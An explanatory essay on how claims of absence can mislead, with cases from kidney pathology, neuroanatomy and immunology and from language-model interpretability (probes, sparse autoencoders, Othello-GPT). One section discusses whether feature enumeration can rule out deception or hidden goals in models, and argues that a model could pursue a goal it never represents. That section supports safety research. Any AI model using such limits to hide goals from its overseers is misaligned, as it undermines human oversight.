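The kidney filters blood through glomeruli, tufts of tiny vessels wrapped in cells called podocytes. The slits between the podocytes' interlocking feet hold protein back. In minimal change disease, large amounts of protein leak into the urine, yet a biopsy under a light microscope shows what *Nephrin autoimmunity* calls "essentially normal glomeruli". An electron microscope shows extensive damage, with podocyte feet flattened and fused.

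Electron microscopy therefore overturned the idea that the filters are structurally normal. Doctors already had reason to doubt it, because a filter that leaks must differ somehow from one that doesn't. They also had evidence of a cause outside the kidney. According to *Is There a Diagnostic and Prognostic Role for Anti-Nephrin Autoantibodies*, researchers showed from 1954 onwards that plasma from people with nephrotic syndrome (heavy protein loss through the kidneys) could cause protein loss in people without it. In 2021 Watts and colleagues reported a possible cause in the blood, antibodies against nephrin, a protein in the slits. Some patients with minimal change disease had these antibodies, which dwindled or disappeared during remission.

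The antibody test can also find nothing. *Potential and pitfalls of measuring circulating anti-nephrin autoantibodies in glomerular diseases* reports that the antibodies were detected in 29% to 44% of patients with minimal change disease, depending on the patients and the test. The figure was as high as 69% among those with active disease who had not yet taken immunosuppressants. A negative test in a treated patient is therefore weak evidence that antibodies played no part in the disease.

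Positive tests have been unreliable too. *Technology Innovation for Discovering Renal Autoantibodies in Autoimmune Conditions* reports that the first tests used the whole outer part of nephrin, which includes segments common to other proteins, and that other laboratories could not reproduce the widespread positive results. A review by Feng and Yu (2026), *Anti-nephrin autoantibodies in podocytopathies*, finds that detection still depends on the test platform and does not fully settle how much of the damage patients' own nephrin antibodies cause.

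Doctors still use the name, as Knehtl, Piko and colleagues (2025) do in the title of their case reports, *Anti-nephrin antibodies in minimal change disease*. It still accurately describes what a light microscope shows. A related label, "idiopathic nephrotic syndrome", means the cause is unknown. Doctors often give it to very young children without taking a biopsy, because steroids usually work quickly, so in those cases the label isn't based on any examination of the tissue.

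### The missing layer of the motor cortex

Anatomists divide the cerebral cortex, the outer sheet of the brain, into layers by the size and packing of the cell bodies. In sensory areas, layer 4 is a thin band of densely packed cells that receives strong input from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Stains for cell bodies show no such band in the primary motor cortex, which helps control movement, so anatomists call this area "agranular". *Cortical control of object‐specific grasp*, a study of marmosets, uses the absence of layer 4 to help identify the motor cortex.

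Yamawaki, Borges and colleagues (2014), in *A genuine layer 4 in motor cortex with prototypical synaptic circuit connectivity*, asked how the cells connect instead of how they look. They had a clue from a gene called *Rorb*, which is most active in layer 4 of the mouse's sensory cortex. It is also active in the motor cortex, in a thinner and weaker band where layer 3 meets layer 5. They treated this as suggestive only. To count as layer 4, they argued, the cells should have the connections typical of layer 4 in sensory areas:

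- strong input from the thalamus;
- output to layers 2 and 3, with little input in return;
- usually, few connections with distant parts of the cortex.

To test for thalamic input, the researchers injected a virus that made cells in the mouse thalamus produce a light-sensitive channel. They then cut slices of motor cortex, activated the thalamic fibres with blue light and recorded from cells at different depths. The response peaked at two depths, one of them about a third of the way down, exactly where the *Rorb* band was. When they mapped local connections, the median signal from this band to layers 2 and 3 was 3.9 picoamps, compared with 1.0 in the opposite direction. Cells in the band also had relatively weak connections with the motor cortex on the other side of the brain.

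The researchers also mapped the input to layers 2 and 3 in the neighbouring sensory cortex, where layer 4 is plainly visible. The motor cortex showed a similar but weaker pattern. This positive control makes the result much more convincing than the gene marker alone. The match was imperfect, since two of the ten cells tested for local input received distinct input from other layers. All the cells in the band had the pyramidal shape common elsewhere in the cortex, whereas layer 4 of the rodent touch area also contains star-shaped cells. But star-shaped cells can't be essential to layer 4, because the primary visual and auditory areas of rodents lack them too.

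In humans, the resemblance is weaker. *Comparative cellular analysis of motor cortex in human, marmoset and mouse* compares gene activity in single nuclei from the human motor cortex and a part of the temporal lobe with a visible layer 4. Two motor cortex cell types closely matched temporal types from deep layer 3 and layer 4, but two other temporal layer 4 types had no match in the motor cortex. One of the matched types was sparser in the motor cortex, where its cells were scattered across layers 3 and 5 instead of forming a band.

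The old observation that the motor cortex has no visible granular layer is correct, but the inference that it has no layer 4-type cells is false. Yamawaki and colleagues conclude that the motor cortex "lost" layer 4 only in how its cells are arranged, not in how they connect. Beul and Hilgetag (2015), in *Towards a “canonical” agranular cortical microcircuit*, think connections are unlikely to stay uniform across areas whose structure varies so much. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the circuit Yamawaki and colleagues found is smaller and simpler than its counterpart in the sensory cortex.

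Anatomists can know that the cells exist and still not know where to draw a boundary around them. *Multiple Transmitter Receptors in Regions and Layers of the Human Cerebral Cortex* tentatively marks out layer 4 of the motor cortex for measurement, although no clear edges were visible. It defines the layer as a stripe just below layer 3 that takes up 3% of the cortex's depth, a thickness borrowed from the neighbouring prefrontal cortex.

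### Null cells

In the early 1970s immunologists divided lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, into T cells and B cells, but some lymphocytes fitted neither group. *Natural Killer Cells and Cytotoxic T Cells* dates the first description of a "null" killer cell, which could destroy antibody-coated cells, to 1973. As *Five decades of natural killer cell discovery* points out, "null" meant that the cells lacked the markers immunologists could detect at the time.

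Rolf Kiessling, a doctoral student in Stockholm, came across such cells while studying how T cells from immunised mice kill tumour cells. He used a test in which dying tumour cells release radioactive chromium. Spleen cells from mice that had never been exposed to the tumour also killed it, which at first looked like background noise. According to *Fifty Years of Natural Killer Cells*, Kiessling and his colleagues then removed the macrophages (scavenging immune cells), T cells and B cells, but the killing continued and in some cases increased. Since no known cell type could be responsible, they inferred a new one and in 1975 named it the natural killer cell.

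The original finding that natural killer cells lack the markers of T and B cells was correct, and immunologists still identify them partly by that lack. *Manufacturing and clinical applications of non‐CAR‐T immune effector cells* gives their basic definition as negative for CD3, a T cell marker, and positive for CD56, another surface protein. Immunologists refined the category by adding a positive marker and a function.

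Whether a label of absence survives is poor evidence of whether the absence was real. The name "null" was dropped even though the absence it described was real, and doctors kept "minimal change disease" after electron microscopy had revealed extensive changes.

### The neuron doctrine

The neuron doctrine is a theory, not a label, but it rests on a claim of absence. In the late nineteenth century, Joseph von Gerlach and Camillo Golgi held that nerve cells form a continuous network. Santiago Ramón y Cajal held that they are separate cells that only touch, "in contiguity but not in continuity" in a translation quoted in *Circuits and Synapses*.

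Cajal could not have seen the gap between two nerve cells, because it is about 20 nanometres wide, roughly a tenth of the smallest distance a light microscope can resolve. Ranvier had faced a similar limit with the membrane of Remak's fibres. Cajal did have useful evidence at a larger scale. Golgi's silver stain fills a few cells and leaves their neighbours pale, so Cajal could follow fibres to where they ended in baskets and tangles around other cells. But Golgi used the same stain and drew the opposite conclusion, so this evidence did not settle whether nerve cells were separate.

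In 1955 Palay and Palade published an electron micrograph of a synapse, the contact point where one nerve cell signals to another. It showed two distinct membranes with a space between them. This supports the doctrine that nerve cells are separate more strongly than another failure to find a connection would have. If two cells are separate, each must have its own membrane at the point of contact, and an electron microscope can show whether it does.

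Electron microscopy also proved the doctrine's opponents right on a different question. In the 1890s two of them, Held and Auerbach, had drawn motor nerve cells densely covered with nerve endings. Supporters of the doctrine dismissed the drawings as artefacts because their own silver stains showed only scattered endings. Electron micrographs from 1956 showed the dense covering. The silver stains had coloured a ring of filaments that only some endings contain, so they missed the rest. In the cerebral cortex, where endings lack this ring, the same stains showed almost no synapses, but George Gray's electron micrographs in 1959 showed synapses on the cells' bodies and branches.

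The doctrine has exceptions. At a gap junction, channels connect the insides of two neighbouring cells and let electrical current pass between them. Cells joined this way are continuous in the sense that current can flow from the inside of one to the inside of the other, but not in the sense of sharing one outer membrane. Physiologists first noticed such coupling in the giant axons of invertebrates. *History of Gap Junction Architecture and Potential Role of Calmodulin* recounts that it surprised them because neighbouring segments of the axon were clearly individual cells with barriers between them. Researchers have also found very thin bridges between nerve cells in mouse and human cortex, but *Nanotubular networks in the aging brain* reports that these have closed ends under an electron microscope.

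Some nerve cells do fuse. *Alternative neural systems* cites giant axons that form in cephalopods, the group that includes squid, when the processes of several cells join. Fusion is more extensive in the nerve net of a comb jelly, a soft-bodied marine animal. In *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore adds insights on the evolution*, Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues (2023) reconstructed five neurons of the net in three dimensions from electron microscope images of successive layers of a young animal. A single continuous membrane enclosed all five.

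The researchers found no synapses or gap junctions between these neurons. This absence is fairly trustworthy because they could readily identify gap junctions elsewhere in the animal and saw synapses from the net onto other cells. Smaller samples from two more animals gave the same result. The researchers suggest that earlier electron microscopists may have missed the fusion because cutting an unbroken series of sections through such a large volume is hard.

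Jokura, Jasek and colleagues (2026), in *Neural connectome of the ctenophore statocyst*, found a second kind of fused neuron in the gravity-sensing organ of the same species. They reconstructed three, each with two to five nuclei inside one membrane. Unlike the neurons in the first net, these three formed synapses with one another, so the same animal has both fused and separate nerve cells. The two studies share an author, and both examined animals no more than a few days old. Burkhardt and colleagues say later stages and other species still need checking.

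The neuron doctrine therefore holds generally, but not in every case. Cajal allowed for this, writing that the separation of nerve cells could have "some exceptions".

### Why these cases cannot give a failure rate

These four claims, one overturned, two refined and one upheld, don't show that most labels of absence eventually fail, because people retell reversals far more often than confirmations. Ranvier's conclusion that Remak's fibres have no myelin has stood for nearly 150 years, but it makes a much less interesting story than his mistake about the membrane.

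Suppose that 1,000 claims of absence have been rechecked and 50 were wrong. If historians retell 80% of the reversals but only 2% of the confirmations, a reader will come across 40 reversals and 19 confirmations. About 68% of the claims in the reader's sample failed, although the true rate is 5%. In general,

$$\frac{\text{reversals retold}}{\text{confirmations retold}} = \frac{\text{reversals}}{\text{confirmations}} \times \frac{a}{b},$$

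where $a$ is the share of reversals that historians retell and $b$ is the share of confirmations. In this example $a/b$ is 40. Nobody knows its value for the history of biology, so nobody can work backwards from the famous cases to the true rate. Adding more famous cases would not help, because the same selection would apply to them.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because a false claim of absence can't become a famous reversal until someone rechecks it with a better instrument. Many claims may never be rechecked, so those that pass for confirmed may include false ones that nobody has tested properly. The agranular label dates from the early twentieth century, but the circuit evidence against its usual interpretation came only in 2014, so a survey in 2000 might have counted the label as correct.

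The count also depends on what one treats as a single claim. "The motor cortex has no visible granular layer" and "the motor cortex has no layer 4 cells" could count as one failure, as one success and one failure, or as one refinement.

A fair estimate would need a list of claims drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out. A historian could take every structure that one anatomy textbook from 1900 describes as absent, settle the wording of each claim, and have them all rechecked with the same modern methods, including those nobody has reason to doubt.

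## First step: say exactly what is absent

The claim "the network has no feature for X", like "the motor cortex has no layer 4", can be true in one sense and false in another. It has at least five meanings, which take different tools to test, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

### Five meanings of "no feature for X"

| Meaning | What bears on it | What may exist all the same |
|---|---|---|
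| The activations hold no information about X | An argument from the input; a probe can refute the claim but not prove it | Nothing about X at that layer |
| No linear probe can read X | Linear probe | The same information in a form that needs another kind of decoder |
| No latent stands for X | Search of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary | A direction for X that a linear probe finds easily |
| The network makes no use of X | Ablation, activation patching, steering | Information about X that a probe reads perfectly |
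| No compact circuit computes X | Circuit analysis | Correct answers about X, built from many small contributions |

Only the claim in the top row implies the others. If a whole layer holds no information about X, no probe can read X there, no latent can track it, and no later layer can recover or use it. The reverse does not hold. A missing latent, for example, may reflect only how one dictionary happened to divide up the activations.

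A model can also contain information that it doesn't use. For example, a model that sorts film reviews into good and bad may represent the language each review is written in without that affecting how it sorts them.

*Scaling Monosemanticity*, which trained sparse autoencoders on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, separates the question of what a latent responds to from the question of whether it affects behaviour. One latent became active at a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme code, and at errors such as division by zero, but not at the same misspelling in English prose. The paper points out that this showed only that the latent responds to bugs. To find out whether it affects behaviour, the researchers used steering, which means setting a latent's strength by hand. At three times the latent's normal maximum, the model invented an error message for correct code. At a large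 negative value, the model gave the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. These settings lie outside the normal range, so the results are better evidence of what the latent can do than of what it usually does. If steering had changed nothing, the researchers would still have found a latent for code errors, and the negative finding would have been only about its effect on behaviour.

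A network can also use X without having a circuit that computes it. For example, the word "not" appears directly in the input, so the network doesn't need to compute whether a sentence contains it. The harder case is a network that gets X right through thousands of small contributions, none of which matters much alone. Someone looking for a compact circuit would correctly find none, but for practical purposes the network would still have the information about X.

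### A truth feature that a linear probe cannot find

Suppose a layer stores two bits along separate directions. The bit $a$ is 1 if the place named in a sentence is correct, and $b$ is 1 if the sentence contains "not". A researcher wants to know whether the layer represents X, the truth of the whole sentence.

| Sentence | $a$ | $b$ | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo is in Peru | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Oslo is in Norway | 1 | 0 | 1 |
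| Oslo is not in Peru | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Oslo is not in Norway | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A sentence is true when the two bits differ. Logicians call this relation the exclusive or, XOR for short.

A linear probe computes $w_1 a + w_2 b$ and outputs "true" if the result exceeds a threshold $t$. It gets "Oslo is in Peru" right only if $t \ge 0$, and it gets the two true sentences right only if $w_1 > t$ and $w_2 > t$. Together these conditions imply $w_1 + w_2 > 2t \ge t$, so the probe also wrongly outputs "true" for "Oslo is not in Norway". Such a probe can therefore get at most three of the four sentences right, which it does if it outputs "true" whenever $a + b$ is more than one half.

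In practice the researcher would probably fit the weights by logistic regression, which turns the weighted sum into a probability and penalises confident mistakes heavily. This does even worse when the four sentences are equally common. If all the weights start at zero, the probe gives every sentence a probability of one half, and its errors (prediction minus truth) are $+\tfrac12, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12, +\tfrac12$ down the table. Only the sentences with $a = 1$ affect the weight on $a$, and their errors, $-\tfrac12$ and $+\tfrac12$, cancel. The same happens for $b$. All four errors affect the constant term, and they cancel too. Training therefore leaves every weight at zero. Because the penalty has only one minimum, these weights are the best fit, and the fitted probe gives every sentence a probability of one half.

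Now give the probe one more input, the product $ab$. Since

$$X = a + b - 2ab,$$

a weighted sum gets every case right. The activations are the same as before, and only the decoder has changed.

The network could make the same change itself. One neuron in the next layer could output $a + b$, and another could output the amount by which $a + b$ exceeds 1. Subtracting twice the second output from the first gives X. The researcher would be correct to report that no linear probe can read truth from the layer. But it would be a serious mistake to infer that the network can't tell true sentences from false ones, since two neurons in the next layer are enough to do so.

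A sparse autoencoder wouldn't help the researcher either. It could reconstruct these activations perfectly with one latent for each bit, so its training doesn't require a third latent that represents truth.

There is some surprising evidence that large models often make the combination readable too. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks took sentences about the locations of cities, some containing "not", and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. He then trained linear probes on activations from one layer of LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 language model. The probes detected almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, a combination for which the model has no obvious use. In a copy of the model with shuffled weights, probes could still detect each word separately, but their accuracy on the combination was no better than the 75% that a simple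 threshold achieves.

One suggestion in the discussion that followed was that the combination is a by-product. If some of the same attention heads handle both features, the activations that "Alice" produces will differ slightly when "not" is also present, and a probe can detect the difference. The model would then have a linearly readable XOR that it neither needs nor uses. If so, a failed linear probe is somewhat stronger evidence of absence in a large trained model than the two-bit example suggests, and a successful probe is weaker evidence that the model uses what the probe found.

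### What a layer cannot fail to contain

The claim in the top row of the table, that the activations hold no information about X, is the strongest, and for most properties people care about it is false. The reason is the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. Mutual information, written $I$, is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Processing can lose such information but can't add any:

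$$I(X; \text{input}) \ge I(X; \text{layer}).$$

A layer can't hold more information about X than the input does, but it can easily hold just as much. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) assume that no two sentences give a network exactly the same activations, which is very likely when each activation is a long list of finely graded numbers. Someone with unlimited computing power could then work out the sentence from the activations. So we know, before training any probe, that the activations of BERT, an early language model, must contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. This doesn't depend on what BERT learned, and would also be true of a network with random weights, as long as its activations were just as distinct.

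Some absences are real, and anyone can establish them without a probe by looking at what reaches the layer. In a model that reads from left to right, the activations at the third word contain no information about the seventh word beyond what the first three suggest. A network that receives text in lower case can't determine which letters were capitals.

A failed probe can't establish such an absence, because a probe's score sets only a lower limit on the information:

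$$I(X; R) \ge H(X) - H_q(X \mid R).$$

$R$ is the activations, $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ before seeing them, and $H_q(X \mid R)$ is the average loss of the probe $q$, all measured in bits. For English parts of speech, Pimentel and colleagues put the initial uncertainty at 3.61 bits, and their probe on BERT reduced it to 0.23. So the activations hold at least 3.38 bits of information about part of speech, and a better probe might show more.

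The results of Pimentel and colleagues also include false negatives, which can be identified from theory. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. Since a word's identity can be recovered from BERT's activations, BERT must hold at least as much information as fastText. Yet in six of the eleven languages, their estimate for BERT was lower. In Turkish, the probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty, while the one on fastText left only 0.23. They had kept the best of 50 probes for each estimate, and they attributed the discrepancy to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited data. Without the theorem, someone could reasonably have concluded from those numbers that BERT lacks grammatical information that fastText has.

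Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best probe they can. Others had preferred simple probes, for fear that a powerful one would learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network represents. Pimentel and colleagues reply that, in terms of information, there is no difference between the two. They are right, but information in this sense has little to do with what most people want to know. Nearly everything is present in the network in this sense, and an unlimited probe would find it, so a useful claim of absence has to name a class of probe. Pimentel and colleagues end by recommending work on how easy information is to extract.

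### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already offered a way to put a number on this. Choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, such as all logistic regressions or all networks of a certain size. The remaining uncertainty about X is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(X \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[r](x)\right],$$

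where $f[r](x)$ is the probability that the predictor $f$, given the activations $r$, assigns to the correct answer $x$. The usable information is the improvement over predictors from the same family that see no activations:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to X) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(X \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(X \mid R).$$

In the truth example, half the sentences are true, so the uncertainty without activations is 1 bit. The best logistic regression on $a$ and $b$ predicts a probability of one half for every sentence. This leaves the uncertainty at 1 bit, so the usable information is zero. If the regressions also receive $ab$, the loss can be made arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information is 1 bit. With no limit on the family, usable information equals ordinary mutual information, which is also 1 bit here.

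Usable information doesn't obey the data-processing inequality, because computation can increase it without adding any information in Shannon's sense. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. For someone with unlimited computing power, it contains everything the plain text does, but for an ordinary reader it contains almost nothing until someone decrypts it. As *Data Checklist* (2024) puts it, a transformation "can only make existing information more usable". Much of the computation in a network's layers does this. A linear probe can fail to read a property at layer 5 and read it easily at layer 20, although layer 20 can't hold more information about it than layer 5 does.

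A large family may contain a predictor that reads X perfectly, but a researcher with a few hundred training examples may not find it, as the Turkish results suggest. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) therefore accounts for limited data in its measure of information. In that framework, too, processing can increase the measured information.

Which family to name depends on the claim. If the claim is that the network keeps no ready-made variable for truth, linear probes are a sensible choice, because later parts of a network begin by taking weighted sums of the activations. If the claim is that the network couldn't act on truth, linear probes are far too weak, and the family should include at least whatever the remaining layers could compute. A careful report might read: "On 2,000 balanced sentences about cities, logistic regression on layer 14 recovered none of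 the 1 bit needed to tell true from false, and a probe with 50 hidden neurons recovered 0.97 bits." "No truth feature" would be a wrong summary of that result. Even a claim this precise can be about the wrong variable, if the network tracks something close to truth instead of truth itself.

### Whether there is a complete list to search

All of this assumes that someone has chosen an X. People who worry about safety also want to establish something broader, that a model contains nothing dangerous, including dangers nobody has thought of. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) proposes a way to do this. If researchers could "identify and enumerate over all features", they could check each one. Listing the neurons would be enough in a model without superposition, but otherwise researchers first have to recover the features, for example with sparse autoencoders.

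Elhage and colleagues themselves point out that any model that has to represent the world will represent bad behaviour, much as a reader needs a concept of deceit to follow a crime novel. "There is no deception feature" would thus be false of any capable model, and it isn't the reassurance people need. Elhage and colleagues suggest instead trying to show that the deception features take no part in particular circuits. This claim is about how the network uses features rather than which ones exist, but it still requires a complete list of the deception features.

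Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, questioned whether a complete list of a network's features exists (*the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*). He accepts the weak hypothesis that networks represent many things as directions. A complete list requires what he calls the strong feature hypothesis, that everything a network does comes down to operations on such directions, each with a single meaning that people can understand. Finding thousands of good examples is little evidence for this stronger hypothesis, though it supports the weak one.

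Smith's main argument, which he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can know or want something tacitly. A chess program that prefers one move to another after searching 200 moves ahead has no internal variable that records why, because the preference comes from the whole search. Many animals behave as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, but they do so through many separate habits, with no representation of that aim inside them. A search for a feature that represents the goal would correctly find nothing, even though the animal pursues it. In a later comment, Smith adds that researchers shouldn't assume that every state of interest has something like the "refusal direction", a single direction that helps control whether a chat model declines a request.

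Smith also doubts that the list has a natural length. A network might represent three colours and three shapes with six directions, but a large enough dictionary could learn nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape. In the extreme, it could learn one for every training example. Some variables, such as a counter of how often the network has repeated a step, may have a clear function but correspond to nothing in the input or output that would let a person recognise them.

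The best reply concerns how networks store things, and Elhage and colleagues gave it two years earlier in an appendix. They consider a nonlinear code that packs two numbers between 0 and 1 into one:

$$t = \frac{\lfloor Zx \rfloor + y}{Z}.$$

With $Z = 10$, $x = 0.37$ and $y = 0.52$, this gives $t = 0.352$. The first decimal place records $x$ roughly and the rest records $y$. No weighted sum of $t$ can separate $x$ from $y$. They think networks are unlikely to use such codes widely, for three reasons. Most of a network's computation is linear, so it would have to unpack the numbers before using them. The sharp steps in the code are hard to learn. And packing and unpacking take up neurons that superposition would probably use better. By their rough count, the simplest version needs 36 neurons before it beats a linear code. One commenter on Smith's essay similarly argued that whenever a network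 has to make a decision, there is a direction at right angles to the boundary between the two outcomes.

These are good reasons to expect networks to store information mostly along directions. There are exceptions, such as the circle on which some language models arrange the days of the week, but a list of features could include circles. The reply doesn't address the chess program, which doesn't store its reasons in any form. Smith concedes that he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights, so nobody knows how much of what matters for safety is tacit in this way. Another commenter observed that current methods can't tell whether the strong hypothesis is false or is true with features people can't understand. The difference matters little for enumeration, because people couldn't check a list of features they don't understand.

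Smith's objection applies to guarantees, not to discoveries. If a researcher finds a direction for deception and steering along it changes what the model does, that result holds whether or not the list is complete. Smith has since written that "is wrong" would have been a better title, and that the strong view is now much less common. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues, including Smith, describe how their team at Google DeepMind turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team has also shifted substantially away from its long-term aim of breaking models down completely into interpretable parts, though he attributes this more to the urgency of present safety work than to doubt about features.

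The dispute matters for reports like the one in which Anthropic found no evidence of dangerous coherent goals in Claude Opus 4.6. If a model can pursue a goal without representing it, even a flawless search of its features could miss the goal, so the evidence against such goals has to come from the behavioural tests.

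## Second step: look for the same thing under another description

A search can fail because the researcher looked for the wrong variable. The same kind of tool may succeed on the same network when someone looks for a different one. The best-documented case is Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on moves from the board game Othello.

### Black and white, mine and yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of opposing discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game.

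Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of squares, such as F4, with no rules or description of the board, and learned to predict a legal next move. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To test whether it tracked the board, the researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty.

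Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer, hardly better than the 26.7% for similar probes on an untrained network. A probe could do almost as well without detecting colour. About 47% of squares are occupied, and a linear probe can easily learn which ones, because each move is recorded as the square it fills. Guessing the colour of those squares at random would then give an error of about 23.5%. Nonlinear probes got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

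Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, went back to linear probes and changed the labels. They marked each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The table gives the share of squares each probe misclassified at its best layer.

| Probe and labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
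|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | – | 0.4% |

The first two moves of a game show why the labels matter. Suppose Black opens at F4. White's reply cannot flip that disc, so it is black on both moves. But the disc is "mine" on move 1, which is Black's turn, and "yours" on move 2, which is White's. If the network stores ownership of F4 along one direction, as $+1$ for mine and $-1$ for yours, the stored value changes sign while the colour stays the same.

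| Whose turn | Disc on F4 | Stored value |
|---|---|---|
| Black's | Black | $+1$ |
| White's | Black | $-1$ |
| Black's | White | $-1$ |
| White's | White | $+1$ |

A linear probe for "black" must give the stored value one fixed weight. A positive weight works on Black's turns but fails on White's, and a negative weight does the opposite. Adding whose turn it is as a second input doesn't help, because this is the exclusive-or problem again, which needs a nonlinear probe. With the new labels, one positive weight works on every move.

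Someone could have predicted this from the rules, because whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it, not on their colour. Nanda and colleagues also found some attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's, which suggests that the network builds its representation of the board in these terms.

To test whether the network uses this board, they edited it by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. The predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Measured against that board, the predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position with the edit and 2.72 without it. The board doesn't explain everything, though, because late in the game the network often settles on the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable.

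Nanda and colleagues say that their results do not contradict those of Li and colleagues, and the measurements are consistent, since no linear probe has read colour well from this network. The mistake was to infer from the lack of a linear representation of colour that the network had no linear representation of the board.

The new labels also help with the worry, expressed in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that the nonlinear probes computed the board and the model did not. That was already unlikely, since nonlinear probes on the untrained network got about a quarter of squares wrong. For a more direct check, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, built a predictor that uses which player placed each disc but never computes the flips. It gets 80% of squares right, more than the linear probe for colour, which gets 74%. For ownership, a similar predictor gets 81% and the linear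 probe gets 99%. So the ownership probe must be reading the effect of flips, while the colour probe gives no evidence of doing so.

Other recent work supports this. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and report that all of them learned the board layout. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites a study that found linear board representations even in networks with one layer and one attention head. Ownership may be an incomplete description, though. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) notes that squares and colours are distinct concepts, a structure that separate probes leave out.

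### Days of the week in a circle

Sometimes a search targets the right variable but assumes the wrong shape. Days of the week don't fit well on a line, because Monday follows Sunday. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, argued against the view that language models represent everything along single lines. They grouped sparse autoencoder latents that had similar directions, then plotted the activations that each group reconstructed on its own. In GPT-2, an early language model, three of the groups showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. In Mistral 7B, they found circles for days and months.

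A search for single directions would split such a circle into parts. Suppose the seven days sit at equal distances around a circle, and a researcher trains a linear probe to read off the day's number, from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday. The best linear probe explains only 66% of the variance and predicts 3 for Monday and 5 for Sunday. The researcher might report a weak representation of the weekday, although two linear readouts, one for each coordinate of the circle, would together identify every day exactly.

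Sparse autoencoders split the circle for a different reason. Rebuilding a point from two general-purpose latents usually requires both to be active, so the penalty on active latents favours many latents that each cover a small part of the circle. Someone inspecting the latents one at a time might find a "Monday" latent and a "Tuesday" latent but nothing that represents the order of the days.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. Meta's Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. The researchers moved the point on the circle to another day or month and replaced everything else in that layer's activations with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer did. GPT-2 also has the circles but got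 only 8 weekday questions right, so a model that has a circle can't necessarily calculate with it.

They concluded that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. Recent work confirms that the circles exist but disputes much of the rest. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of one of the original models. Asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and only later converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction produced "14". The sum forms at layer 18, but the circle for the answer can't be read reliably until layers 22 to 25.

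This is consistent with the earlier interventions, because if the circle represents the month named in the question, moving the point will change the answer whatever arithmetic follows. The experiment showed that the model uses the circle, but not that it calculates by rotating around it.

The circles may not need a computational purpose. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) note that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them. They prove that in word-embedding models, which learn a list of numbers for each word, this symmetry governs the geometry of the representations.

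Researchers also disagree about whether models represent time continuously between one day and the next. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved the activation a little towards Sunday and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday, and took this as evidence of a continuous notion of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured the shift in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it by a similar amount, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Weekdays in 49,678 excerpts of ordinary web text did not fill the gaps either. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle.

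The model did represent the time of day, but along a direction almost perpendicular to the circle. Moving the activation around the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted, while an equally large move off the circle shifted it by one to two hours. A researcher who looked for the time of day only on the circle would have missed it.

### Planning in a "model-free" agent

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, the survey *World Models* (2026) describes model-free methods as learning from interaction "without requiring an explicit predictive model of the environment". "Model-free" is therefore a label of absence that describes the training method. The designers left out an explicit model of the environment, but the network may still have learned one.

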